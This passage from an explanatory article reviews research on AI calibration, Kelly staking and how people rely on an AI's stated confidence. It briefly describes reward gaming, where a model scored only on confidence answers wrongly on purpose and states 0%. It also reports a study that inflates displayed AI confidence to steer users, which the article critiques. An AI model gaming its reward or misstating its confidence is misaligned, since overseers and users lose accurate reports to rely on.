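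Many of the agents in KellyBench, the simulated football season in which all five models lost money on average, failed the second requirement. Almost every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, yet Grady and colleagues found that in 9 of the 25 runs, the agent used neither Kelly nor any other principled rule to size its bets. In 7 runs, the agent wrote code for Kelly stakes and never called it. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for quarter-Kelly stakes, repeatedly failed to call it, and accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match. Six runs ended with no money left. In one of the better runs, GPT-5.4 concluded from its results that it had no edge and cut its stakes to pennies, which is close to the Kelly stake for a bettor with no edge. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may carry out their plans more reliably.

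The four agents made nearly the same forecasts for the World Cup, naming the same most likely result in 92% of the matches, but their returns on the money they staked ranged from −18.1% for Claude to +10.3% for Grok. The difference came mainly from how much they staked and how often they bet against the market price. Grok staked more when it was more confident (the correlation was 0.85) and rarely bet against the market. Gemini staked an average of $84 out of a possible $100, almost regardless of the match, and returned 3.7%. Claude staked slightly less as its confidence rose.

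Reading the odds wasn't enough to improve a model's betting. Claude cited them in every forecast but bet against the market most often, while Gemini mentioned them in only 12% of its forecasts and bet against them in 14% of its bets. Grok's result doesn't show that graded stakes helped, because someone who put $100 on the market's favourite in every match would have earned 10%, about the same return as Grok, without using an AI. The tournament had fewer surprises than the odds implied, so any rule that backed favourites was likely to look good.

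Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, show that a forecaster can score better than the market and still lose money. In their example, an event has three possible outcomes, and tickets that pay $1 if their outcome happens cost 80, 10 and 10 cents. The forecaster puts the chances at 64%, 32% and 4%, while the true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. Both the forecaster and the market are badly wrong, but the forecaster has the better Brier score. A Kelly bettor who trusts the forecast and has $100 spends $64, $32 and $4 on the three outcomes. That buys 80, 320 and 40 tickets, which pay $8 + $32 + $32 = $72 on average, so she loses $28 on average.

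A Kelly bettor's money grows if the forecaster is closer to the truth than the market, as measured logarithmically. The example is consistent with this rule, because the forecaster gave only a 4% chance to the outcome that was 80% likely, which puts it further from the truth than the market by that measure. A principal who uses Kelly stakes should therefore judge an adviser by a logarithmic score.

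For bettors who judge by the Brier score, Gu and colleagues derive a different rule: buy tickets in proportion to the forecast minus the price, and bet against an outcome when the difference is negative. The expected profit is then

(forecaster's score − market's score) + squared distance between forecast and price − trading costs.

The score here is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so higher is better. In the example, the first term is 0.062 and the second is 0.078, so the bettor makes money as long as trading costs stay below 0.14. Because of the second term, a forecaster who scores slightly worse than the market can still make a profit.

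A test of the rule used 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models, with real market prices but simulated trades. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly better than the market. With stakes that grew with the gap between forecast and price, these models returned 29%, 27% and 39% respectively. Full Kelly stakes on the same forecasts lost nearly everything for Fable 5 and Gemini, and the results for GPT-5.6 Sol were too erratic to support a conclusion. The forecasts weren't close enough to the true probabilities to justify stakes that large. The simulation assumed that the trades wouldn't move prices, so real returns would probably be lower.

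A smaller test found that stakes proportional to the claimed edge made losses much worse. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed 58 trades that an AI agent had proposed on the prediction market Polymarket, changing only the trading rule. Equal stakes lost 10.7%, and stakes proportional to the edge lost 55.5%. Poor forecasts can explain why this result differs from that of Gu and colleagues. The agent's Brier score was 0.329, worse than saying 50% every time, so its largest claimed edges were often its largest errors.

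Wang and colleagues then removed trades with stale prices, low confidence or too little trading volume, among other problems. Equal stakes on the remaining 42 trades lost 4.7%, and quarter-Kelly stakes gained 15.9%. The sample is small, but the result fits the arithmetic of overbetting.

Asking a model to bet can also reveal its confidence. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) reports a pilot experiment in which three models predicted whether six other models would answer 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. The predicting models began with a million units of a fictional currency and could stake between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction, at even odds. Their predictions were right 74% of the time for stakes up to 1,000, 76% for stakes up to 10,000, 89% for stakes up to 40,000, and 99% above that, where only 2 of 170 predictions were wrong.

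The models' wagers ranked their predictions very well, but the stakes were far from proportional to the edge. At even odds, 74% accuracy is an edge of 24 points and 99% is an edge of 49, about twice as large, yet the largest stakes were at least 40 times the smallest. Some concentration made sense because a model had to spread its money over 150 predictions in each round, but anyone who copied the stakes would have put almost nothing on predictions that were right three times in four. Betting also didn't clearly make the models more accurate, since the difference between 81.5% accuracy with wagers and 79.1% without could be due to chance.

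### Training models to state honest confidence

Ordinary grading rewards guessing. If a right answer scores 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, then any guess that might be right scores better on average than "I don't know". The grade also ignores stated confidence, so training does nothing to keep that confidence accurate. Nel suggests that this is one reason models are overconfident. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, cites two earlier studies in which calibration worsened after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

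The penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for wrong answers, which OpenAI proposed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* in September 2025, makes such guesses costly. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which expands to *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*. The *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*.

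Training a model across a range of thresholds can teach it to grade its confidence, whereas a single threshold teaches it only when to answer. If both payoffs are multiplied by 1 − *t*, a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*, just like a ticket that costs *t* and pays 1 if the answer is right. Suppose a model that states confidence *c* has to buy a ticket at every price from 0 to *c*. Over all those prices, it earns a total of *c* − *c*²/2 if it is right and loses *c*²/2 if it is wrong. This total equals minus half the squared error of its stated confidence, plus a constant 1/2 if it is right. A model that answers well at every threshold therefore also minimises its Brier score.

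Reinforcement learning can use the squared error directly. Let *y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let the reward be

*y* − (*c* − *y*)².

As with the Brier score, the expected penalty is (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), so it is smallest when the model states exactly *p*. A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*. The absolute difference between *c* and *y* is not proper, because a model with a 60% chance of being right would minimize its expected penalty by stating 100%.

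The reward also has to include the first *y*, because a model scored only on its confidence could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0%, and get a perfect score. With *y* included, a model that states its actual chance of being correct, *p*, has an expected reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so improving its answers always increases its expected reward. Rewarding a low ECE would also be a mistake, because a model could earn the maximum reward by always stating its overall accuracy, like the base-rate adviser.

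*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) extends the method to agents that work in many steps. The agent attempts each task several times and states its confidence at every step. A proper scoring rule then compares each stated confidence with whether the attempt succeeded. Training strengthens the steps that did better than the rest of the group, both in outcome and in the quality of their confidence. An optional term discourages confidence figures close to 0% or 100%. The method targets the overconfidence that agents showed halfway through long tasks, because it penalises a confidence of 77% stated early in an attempt that later fails.

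All of these methods require knowing which answers were right. *Position* notes that the model can't determine this itself, so training needs an outside source of truth. A program can quickly check answers in mathematics and programming, but the outcomes of the buyer's lots may not be known for months. Calibration varies so much from task to task that a model trained to state its chances accurately on mathematics problems may still overstate the chance that a lot will sell at a profit.

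## Do people scale their reliance to stated confidence?

Even if an AI's stated chances are accurate for the buyer's lots, she still has to decide how much to stake on each one. Many people choose stakes badly even when they know the exact odds.

### Betting on a coin with known odds

Besides simulating players, Haghani and Dewey gave 61 real people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. The instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Players could bet any part of their balance on either side and kept what they had at the end, up to a cap of $250. They learned of the cap only when a winning bet would have taken them to it. Most of the players were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms.

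Only 21% of the players reached the cap or came close, compared with about 95% in the simulations with steady stakes of 10% to 20%. Another 28% went bust, and the rest finished with $75 on average. The coin landed heads on 59.6% of 7,253 flips, close to the promised rate.

The average stake was 15% of the balance, which would have been a good stake for every flip. But players swung between betting too little and betting too much. For example, nine bets of 5% and one bet of everything also average about 15%, but the all-in bet has a 40% chance of ending the game. Eighteen players bet their whole balance on a single flip.

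Milder swings in the stake also slow growth. The growth lost to ups and downs rises with the square of the stake, so varying the stake from round to round lowers average growth by about half the variance of the stake. A player who always stakes 15% of her money on this coin grows it by about 1.9% a flip. If she alternates between staking nothing and staking 30%, her average stake is still 15%, but her money grows by only 0.7% a flip.

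Many players also bet on the wrong side. Forty-one bet on tails at least once, and 29 did so more than five times. Most of them probably believed the coin favoured heads, since three-quarters of those who answered a later question said they did. The 13 who bet on tails most often were more likely to do so after a run of heads, as if tails were due. Others thought it best to raise their bets after a loss. Only five players had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of those did little better than break even or double their money. Haghani and Dewey saw no sign that play improved during the half-hour.

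These players had the correct probability, and an AI adviser's stated confidence could give them no more than that. Most would have done better if they had been told to bet 15% of their money on heads every time. People might take more care with their own savings than with $25 from a researcher, but the experiment gives little reason to assume that an accurate probability leads to a sensible stake.

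### Following confidence and benefiting from it

Displaying an AI's confidence can change how often people follow its advice without improving their decisions. People who follow advice more often when the AI is more confident don't necessarily follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. For example, if an AI's 90% confidence recommendations are correct no more often than its 60% ones, a buyer who follows only the 90% recommendations is responding to confidence but is no better at telling good advice from bad.

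Whether decisions improve depends on what they are compared with. Guo and colleagues compare how well the person and the AI do together with how well either would have done alone, and with the best possible combination of the person's first answers and the AI's recommendations. To find out what a confidence display adds, researchers also need a group that receives the same advice without the display.

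In an early experiment, reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 people predict, with an AI's help, whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants who saw the AI's confidence were more selective about switching to its answer, but the person and AI together were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because people and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same cases.

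Suppose an AI recommends 100 lots to a buyer, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence, and both figures are accurate. If she buys them all, she makes the right decision on 54 of the first group and 24 of the second, or 78 in total. If she follows the AI only on the 90% lots and judges the rest herself, the total depends on her own accuracy. It rises to 84 if she is right about 75% of the remaining lots, but stays at 78 if she is right about 60% of them, even though she relied on the AI only where it was most accurate.

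But she could still profit from the confidence figures by moving money from the weaker lots to the stronger ones, which takes no judgement of her own. An experiment that requires an answer to every question and weights all answers equally can't detect this benefit, so its results may understate how useful stated confidence is to someone who can choose how much to stake.

### Probabilities on puzzles and law-school questions

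*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared AI advice that gave only an answer with advice that also gave a probability for every option. In one experiment, 100 people in five groups each solved ten visual puzzles, six of which the AI got right. People without help got 24.6% right, and the groups with AI advice got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that saw probabilities scored highest, but the differences among the groups with advice could easily be due to chance.

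People didn't fully use the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to that group's answers. The rule took the AI's answer when the AI's top option was far enough ahead of its second, and otherwise kept the participant's. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. They devised the rule after the experiment, so it might do less well on new puzzles.

In another experiment, 80 people each answered ten law-school admission questions, again with an AI that answered six correctly. The table compares the group that saw only the AI's answer with the group that also saw probabilities.

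| What people saw | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI's mistakes, but they also rejected more of its right answers. Because right answers were more common, their overall accuracy was slightly lower. With 20 people in each group, the difference may be due to chance, but nothing suggests that showing probabilities helped. Both groups also scored below the 60% they would have got by copying every answer from the AI.

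A group that read the AI's written explanations did better on these questions. They chose the AI's answer 89.2% of the time when it was right, corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes and scored 72.5%.

### A 20-point gain that needs another explanation

A more recent experiment seems to show a large benefit from calibrated confidence. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After a first attempt, participants saw an AI's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence was "calibrated" and by 2 points when it was "miscalibrated".

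These figures come from a single simulated AI, not two different systems. The researchers scripted it to be right on ten of the 20 puzzles, and every participant saw the same advice. They classed a puzzle as calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and as miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Eight puzzles were calibrated and seven were miscalibrated. The AI expressed medium confidence on the other five.

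But calibration is a property of many claims taken together. A perfectly calibrated AI is wrong on one in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, and this experiment's rule would count each of those wrong answers as miscalibrated.

The way the researchers sorted the puzzles can explain most of the gap. Suppose a participant can't tell right advice from wrong and judges it only by the label. Her first answer is right 26% of the time, about the average in the pilot study. When she and the AI disagree, she adopts its answer 60% of the time if the label is high and 20% of the time if it is low.

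| AI's answer and label | How the study classed it | Change in her accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | Calibrated | +44 points |
| Wrong, low confidence | Calibrated | −5 points |
| Wrong, high confidence | Miscalibrated | −16 points |
| Right, low confidence | Miscalibrated | +15 points |

If each class contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers, she gains about 20 points on the calibrated puzzles and nothing on the miscalibrated ones. That is close to the actual result, although she ignored whether the AI was calibrated. The real participants may have been more discerning, but we can't tell from the accuracy figures alone.

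In Fregosi and colleagues' experiment, the confidence labels did change how much people relied on the advice. People resisted correct advice more when its stated confidence was lower, with resistance scores of 0.53 for high confidence, 1.44 for medium and 5.96 for low. They also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice, by 2.48 to 1.87 on a four-point scale. The difference in usefulness ratings between calibrated and miscalibrated advice was much smaller, at 2.21 to 2.09.

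People responded to the labels even though the labels were nearly worthless. Only eight of the 15 high or low labels matched the quality of the answer. The experiment had no group without labels, so it can't show whether the labels made people do worse. All participants also solved the same puzzles in the same order, and the first three never included a wrong answer or a misleading label. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that learning or differences in difficulty could have affected the results.

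A direct test would randomly assign people to one of two AIs that give identical answers but differ in how well their stated confidence matches their success rate. The difference in accuracy between the two groups' final answers would measure the value of calibration.

### When the AI is worse than the person

The effect of a confidence display may also depend on how accurate the AI is. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 people identify objects in 192 blurred images. Each person worked with one of three AIs: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. About half the participants saw only the AI's top answer. The others saw all 16 possible answers, each shaded a darker green the more confident the AI was in it.

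Displaying the AI's confidence raised the odds of a right final answer by 14% with the best AI, lowered them by 23% with the worst, and made no clear difference with the middle one. Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 73% of the time when shown the best AI's confidence, and about 64% when shown the worst's.

In this experiment, reliance moved in the opposite direction from accuracy. Displaying the AI's confidence reduced the odds that people would change their first answer by 30% with the best AI and raised them by 56% with the worst. People who saw the best AI's confidence relied on it less when they were sure of their own answers. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues think this helped them avoid following the AI when it was unsure.

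The researchers suspect that the worst AI did harm because its confidence was also the most poorly calibrated, but they can't separate this from the effect of its low accuracy. The display may also have affected the results, because it showed the AI's second and third choices and so gave people more answers to switch to. With only 20 to 24 people in each group, chance differences between the groups could explain part of these effects.

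An AI that is less accurate than its user overall can still be useful if its confidence identifies the cases where it is more accurate. Suppose the buyer judges 70% of lots correctly, whether or not the AI is confident about them. The AI is confident about a quarter of the lots and is right on 90% of those but only 50% of the rest, which makes it right 60% of the time overall. If she follows it only on the confident quarter, her accuracy rises to 75%. If the AI instead stated high confidence on a quarter where it is right only half the time, following it there would make her less accurate than she is alone.

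### How sure people are of themselves

A person's own confidence also affects how much they follow advice. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants rated their confidence in a first decision from 0 to 100. Each additional point made them about 0.49 percentage points less likely to change the decision after AI advice, so someone who gave a rating of 90 was roughly 20 percentage points less likely to change than someone who gave a rating of 50. Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern among 27 people solving visual puzzles. Each step up a five-point confidence scale cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%.

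People with stronger evidence of their own should resist advice more, so this is sensible as long as self-confidence reflects accuracy, but often it doesn't. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, had 128 people make 20 income predictions each without AI help. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than five percentage points for 116 of them, was within five points of it for 11, and fell more than five points below it for one.

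Overconfidence of this kind can lead a buyer to stake heavily on a lot that is as likely to lose money as to make it. Suppose half of all lots sell at a profit. She puts one lot's chance at 80%, and the AI independently puts it at 40%. Multiplying the odds gives a combined chance of about 73%, which justifies staking 45% of her money on even terms. But if her 80% should have been 60%, the combined chance is 50% and she should stake nothing. Her inflated estimate leads to this mistake even if the AI's confidence is accurate.

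### Confidence spreads from the AI to the user

Working with an AI may also change how sure people are of their own judgement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people make 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI, and then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average stated confidence was also 80%. When working with the AI, participants gave their own answer and confidence on each question before they saw the AI's.

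Li and colleagues measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's. The gap shrank in the second stage and was still smaller than at the start after the AI was removed. People's accuracy stayed at about 64% across the three stages. The gap shrank less when participants learned after each question whether they had been right, and in that group the change was no longer statistically clear in the third stage. The change was about the same whether the AI advised people, shared the decision with them or made the decision itself while they watched.

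In the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving their confidence towards the AI's meant moving it further from their own accuracy. The table shows what such a shift could cost someone who is right 64% of the time and uses the Kelly formula to size even-money bets on her own judgement.

| Confidence in her own judgement | Stake | Growth per round |
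|---|---|---|
| 64% (accurate) | 28% | +4.0% |
| 72% (halfway to the AI's) | 44% | +2.5% |
| 80% (same as the AI's) | 60% | −2.9% |

Asking users for their estimate before showing them the AI's prevents them from copying the AI on that question. It doesn't prevent this slower drift in confidence, which occurred in the experiment even though participants always gave their own estimate first. A system that combines the two estimates may therefore treat a user's confidence as separate evidence when it partly comes from earlier exposure to the AI.

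Among participants who received AI advice, those with larger calibration errors were less likely to adopt it, whether it was right or wrong, so they seem to have resisted advice in general. They also had lower final accuracy. These correlations don't prove that the drift caused the mistakes.

The evidence for the drift has gaps. No group worked through all three stages without an AI, so practice could account for part of the change. All participants saw an AI with the same average confidence, so the experiment can't show that a less confident AI would have made people less confident. Li and colleagues point out that some participants who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which suggests more than a general rise in confidence. But extreme ratings often become less extreme when measured again, with or without an AI.

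People's confidence in their final decisions moved even closer to the AI's. Among those who received advice, the average gap was 7.9 percentage points for their first answers and 3.0 for their final ones. Moving closer is reasonable when a person adopts the AI's answer and the AI is calibrated, because the AI's confidence then matches the chance that the answer is correct.

Copying a good AI can improve both accuracy and calibration. In a second experiment, Cau and Spano gave some of 159 participants advice from an AI that was right on about 60% of its low-confidence cases and 90% of its high-confidence ones. Anyone who copied both its answers and its confidence would have been right 75% of the time and almost perfectly calibrated. Participants who answered first and then saw the advice became more accurate and better calibrated than those without AI help. Cau and Spano attribute these gains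 to excessive agreement with the AI rather than careful assessment of its advice, so participants would have had little protection if the AI had been worse.

### Expert teams that ignored the numbers

Confidence scores had little influence when experienced trivia players could weigh other evidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) followed 23 players through 24 matches with AI teammates. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer before seeing answers from two AI agents, each with a confidence score and a short explanation. The team then gave its final answer.

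The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. A randomly chosen AI answer was right 59.4% of the time, and always picking the better of the two AI answers would have scored only 77.6%. Yet confidence did not strongly predict whether a team switched. A researcher who watched recordings of the matches noted the reasons teams gave for their choices. Teams cited confidence scores for only about 2% of their revised answers, and little more than half of those answers were right.

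Teams mostly relied on their own knowledge or on agreement between the two AIs. They switched answers 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same right answer, compared with 45% when the AIs disagreed. They also read the explanations. On one question, an AI with 95% confidence agreed with a team's first answer, while another gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The team preferred the second AI's explanation because it cited the text of the question, and switched to its answer, which was correct.

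The teams lost little by ignoring the confidence scores. When people and AI disagreed, confidence was hardly better than chance at identifying the right answer. Different people had built the 16 agents, so 90% from one didn't mean the same as 90% from another. One team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

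The teams therefore became selective and made better decisions without scaling their reliance to stated confidence. Gor and colleagues observed the matches without varying the confidence scores, so they can't rule out that confidence had an indirect influence, since an AI might, for instance, write better explanations when it is more confident. The players were also experts who could discuss each answer, which may be why they paid less attention to confidence than the people in the logic-puzzle experiment.

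### Choosing how much to risk

The experiments on AI advice described above, like most research on reliance, measured whether people kept or changed an answer, not how much they were willing to risk on it. Studies that let people choose a stake seem to be rare, though researchers have used repeated betting games to study trust in AI.

Asking people how confident they are in their final answer is only a partial substitute for measuring how much they stake on it. Participants usually lose nothing by overstating their confidence, unlike buyers, who can lose much of their capital. The coin players also show that people can believe the right probability and still bet recklessly.

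One choice in the trivia matches resembled setting a stake. On questions where players raced to answer first, an AI teammate could answer without asking the team. A right answer earned ten points, while a wrong one could lose the team five points and barred all its members from answering. Teams could limit this risk by muting the AI for the rest of the game, but they couldn't adjust the amount at risk.

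The teams decided whether to mute their AIs mainly based on the AIs' recent accuracy. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have with their AIs active throughout. Together, the teams captured 79% of the gain available to someone who knew in advance which questions the AI would get wrong. But they muted the AI too late in 73% of cases, after it might already have lost them points, and too early in 18%, by an average of about ten questions in a game of 20.

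## Can miscalibrated confidence be corrected by users or designers?

If an AI states 80% whenever the true chance is 70%, a buyer who knows this can subtract ten points and stake 40% of her money at even odds instead of 60%. She might learn the size of the error from experience or from the developer. The developer could also correct the number before she sees it, or deliberately distort it in the hope that people will use the AI better.

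### Learning to discount

People can quickly learn to discount an AI's stated confidence when conditions are good. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right in each of 50 rounds. Each round showed moving coloured dots for one second, then the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with its confidence to the nearest 10%. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could rely only on the stated confidence. After each round, they learned whether they had judged correctly, and earned a cent if they had.

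The AI was right half the time for everyone, but its confidence followed one of four patterns.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first ten rounds | Correct judgements, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher confidence when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

With the reversed scale, 44% of participants still judged no more than 60% of the last 20 rounds correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

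Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of how people translate the AI's stated confidence *c* into a perceived chance *v* that it is right:

ln(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *a* + *w* × ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

Baseline trust, *a*, shifts every estimate up or down, and *w* is the person's sensitivity to the stated figure. Someone with *a* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the AI at its word. After each round, the person compares *v* with the result *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both quantities in proportion to the surprise:

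change in *a* = learning rate × (*g* − *v*)

change in *w* = learning rate × (*g* − *v*) × ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, from research on conditioning. Trust and sensitivity have separate learning rates, which also depend on whether the AI was right. With the average values for the overconfident AI, a new user treats a stated confidence of 70% as about 75%. If that answer is wrong, she treats the next 70% as about 67%. By the last round, average baseline trust in this AI had fallen from 0.62 to −1.9, and sensitivity had risen from around 0.5 to nearly 3. Users who failed with the reversed scale ended with a sensitivity close to zero, so they had learned to ignore the stated confidence but not to reverse it.

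The confidence figure in this experiment was unusually informative. Someone who knew the pattern could have correctly judged whether the AI was right on 97% of its answers. The distributions that Li and Steyvers used imply that the overconfident AI was right about 95% of the time when it stated 80% confidence, but only about 26% of the time when it stated 70%. People only had to find the threshold between the two. Few real systems have such a clear threshold. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average confidence in its chart readings was close to 100%, but many of them were wrong.

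Choosing a stake also takes more knowledge than calling an answer right or wrong. A player who has noticed that answers given with 80% confidence are usually right will do well in this game without knowing whether to stake 40% or 90% on them.

The buyer gets her results months later and learns little from each one. If lots rated at 80% have a true probability of 70%, she needs about 84 finished lots with that rating before the ten-point gap equals two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Until then, she either bets too much or guesses at a discount, for instance by staking half the Kelly amount.

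Without feedback, people may not learn how reliable a model is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right later persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the model that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 48%. The models gave no probabilities, so the experiment concerns trust in an adviser more than how people interpret stated confidence. But a model that is always wrong should be much easier to detect than one that overstates its chance of being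 right by ten percentage points.

### Trust after confident errors

Users who do get feedback can discount an AI's confidence too much. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) ran a betting game at ETH Zürich in which people decided whether an AI's answer was right and bet up to ten cents on their decision. The 60 questions had invented premises, so nobody could look up the answers. The AI was normally right 70% of the time, with confidence between 45% and 85% on right answers and between 20% and 55% on wrong ones. For one group, it gave five wrong answers in a row after the tenth question, with confidence between 70% and 100%, and then returned to its earlier pattern.

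The group that saw the confident errors bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that never saw them. Afterwards, the first group earned 4.0 cents a question and the second earned 5.2. The first group's bets fell by 1.4 cents from before the errors to after them. A third group instead saw five right answers given with very low confidence. Their bets fell less, but they earned only 4.2 cents a question.

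Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct decisions up to question 40 | Correct decisions after question 40 | Earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 2.9¢ |

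People who saw the AI make five errors still judged it almost as well as the group that saw none, and smaller bets account for roughly two-thirds of their lost earnings. People who saw nine errors bet about as much as those who saw five but made many more wrong decisions, at least until question 40.

Some caution made sense at first, because the AI had never been confidently wrong before and five such errors in a row suggested that something had changed. But players who saw the five errors bet no more after question 40 than before it, although the AI had by then been behaving normally for 25 questions. Like Kelly's gambler with his weekly dollar, these players faced a fixed limit on each bet, so small bets didn't protect them from ruin. They would have earned most on average by betting all ten cents whenever they thought their decision was more likely right than wrong.

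The distrust also spread across question types. When the confident errors occurred only in mathematics questions or only in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other. Language models are often overconfident about one kind of question and accurate about another, so this spread can lead users to distrust accurate answers.

### Telling users about the error

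Warning users that an AI's confidence is miscalibrated could save them from having to learn it slowly through experience. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants identified American cities from photographs, first alone and then with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants practiced on ten photographs, then judged 30 more without being told the right answers.

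In the first experiment, participants had no help in judging the AI's confidence, and only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed the problem. In the second, a notice described the AI's confidence as too low, accurate or too high, and after each practice photograph participants also saw whether they had been right. This time, 74% recognised the overconfidence.

| | Calibrated AI, no help | Overconfident AI, no help | Overconfident AI, notice and feedback |
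|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse rate (following wrong advice) | 28% | 41% | 32% |
| Disuse rate (rejecting right advice) | 73% | 73% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy from the advice | 11.9 points | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The notice and feedback made people follow wrong advice less often, but also reject right advice more often, and the small difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Participants had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence, although the answers were as good as before. With the underconfident AI, 76% recognised the problem, yet participants still rejected about as much right advice as without the notice and feedback, and gained only 7.0 points, compared with 6.5.

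The wording of the notice may have been partly to blame. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the actual gap was 10. Anyone who used the example as a guide would have subtracted twice as much as they should have. A statement such as "when this AI says 80%, it is right 70% of the time" would give users a figure to calculate with. The experiments can't show whether that would work. They also can't separate the effect of the notice from that of feedback, because users always received the two together.

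However, a developer who can write that sentence can also make the AI display 70%. The developer may have thousands of recorded outcomes, while one user may have only a few dozen, and can correct the figure for everyone or train the model to give well-calibrated confidence estimates.

### Adjusting confidence to the way people use it

Some researchers propose going beyond accuracy. If people respond badly to accurate figures, a designer might get better decisions by showing them inaccurate ones.

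Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, had people classify paintings, city photographs, sarcastic comments and census records on a sliding scale, then gave them advice from an "AI" and let them revise their answers. The advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants, and it was roughly calibrated. In the first round, people adjusted their answers only about half the time after seeing the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted a model of this behaviour and searched for the confidence levels that would lead to the best final answers.

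Their adjustment changes the AI's confidence but not its recommendation. If *A* is the log-odds of the AI's original confidence in the answer it favours, the adjusted log-odds are α*A* + β. Here α scales the original log-odds and β sets a minimum for the adjusted ones. With α = 1 and β = 1, for instance, an AI that barely favours one answer states 73% confidence in it.

The inflated advice improved final accuracy in nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, the gain was 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. Accuracy rose most where the AI had the largest lead over people. It judged about 90% of the paintings correctly, compared with about 64% for people alone. Participants in the first round had reached only about 76% with ordinary advice, so almost anything that made them follow it more often would have helped. Inflated advice from an AI less accurate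 than its users could do harm.

Vodrahalli and colleagues also report that people became more confident in the right answers. Their measure adds up confidence in right answers and subtracts confidence in wrong ones. It isn't a proper scoring rule, because it rewards exaggeration and can't be used to detect overbetting. If a buyer took the 73% literally when the true chance was 50%, she would stake 46% of her money at even odds, and her money would typically shrink by about 11% a round.

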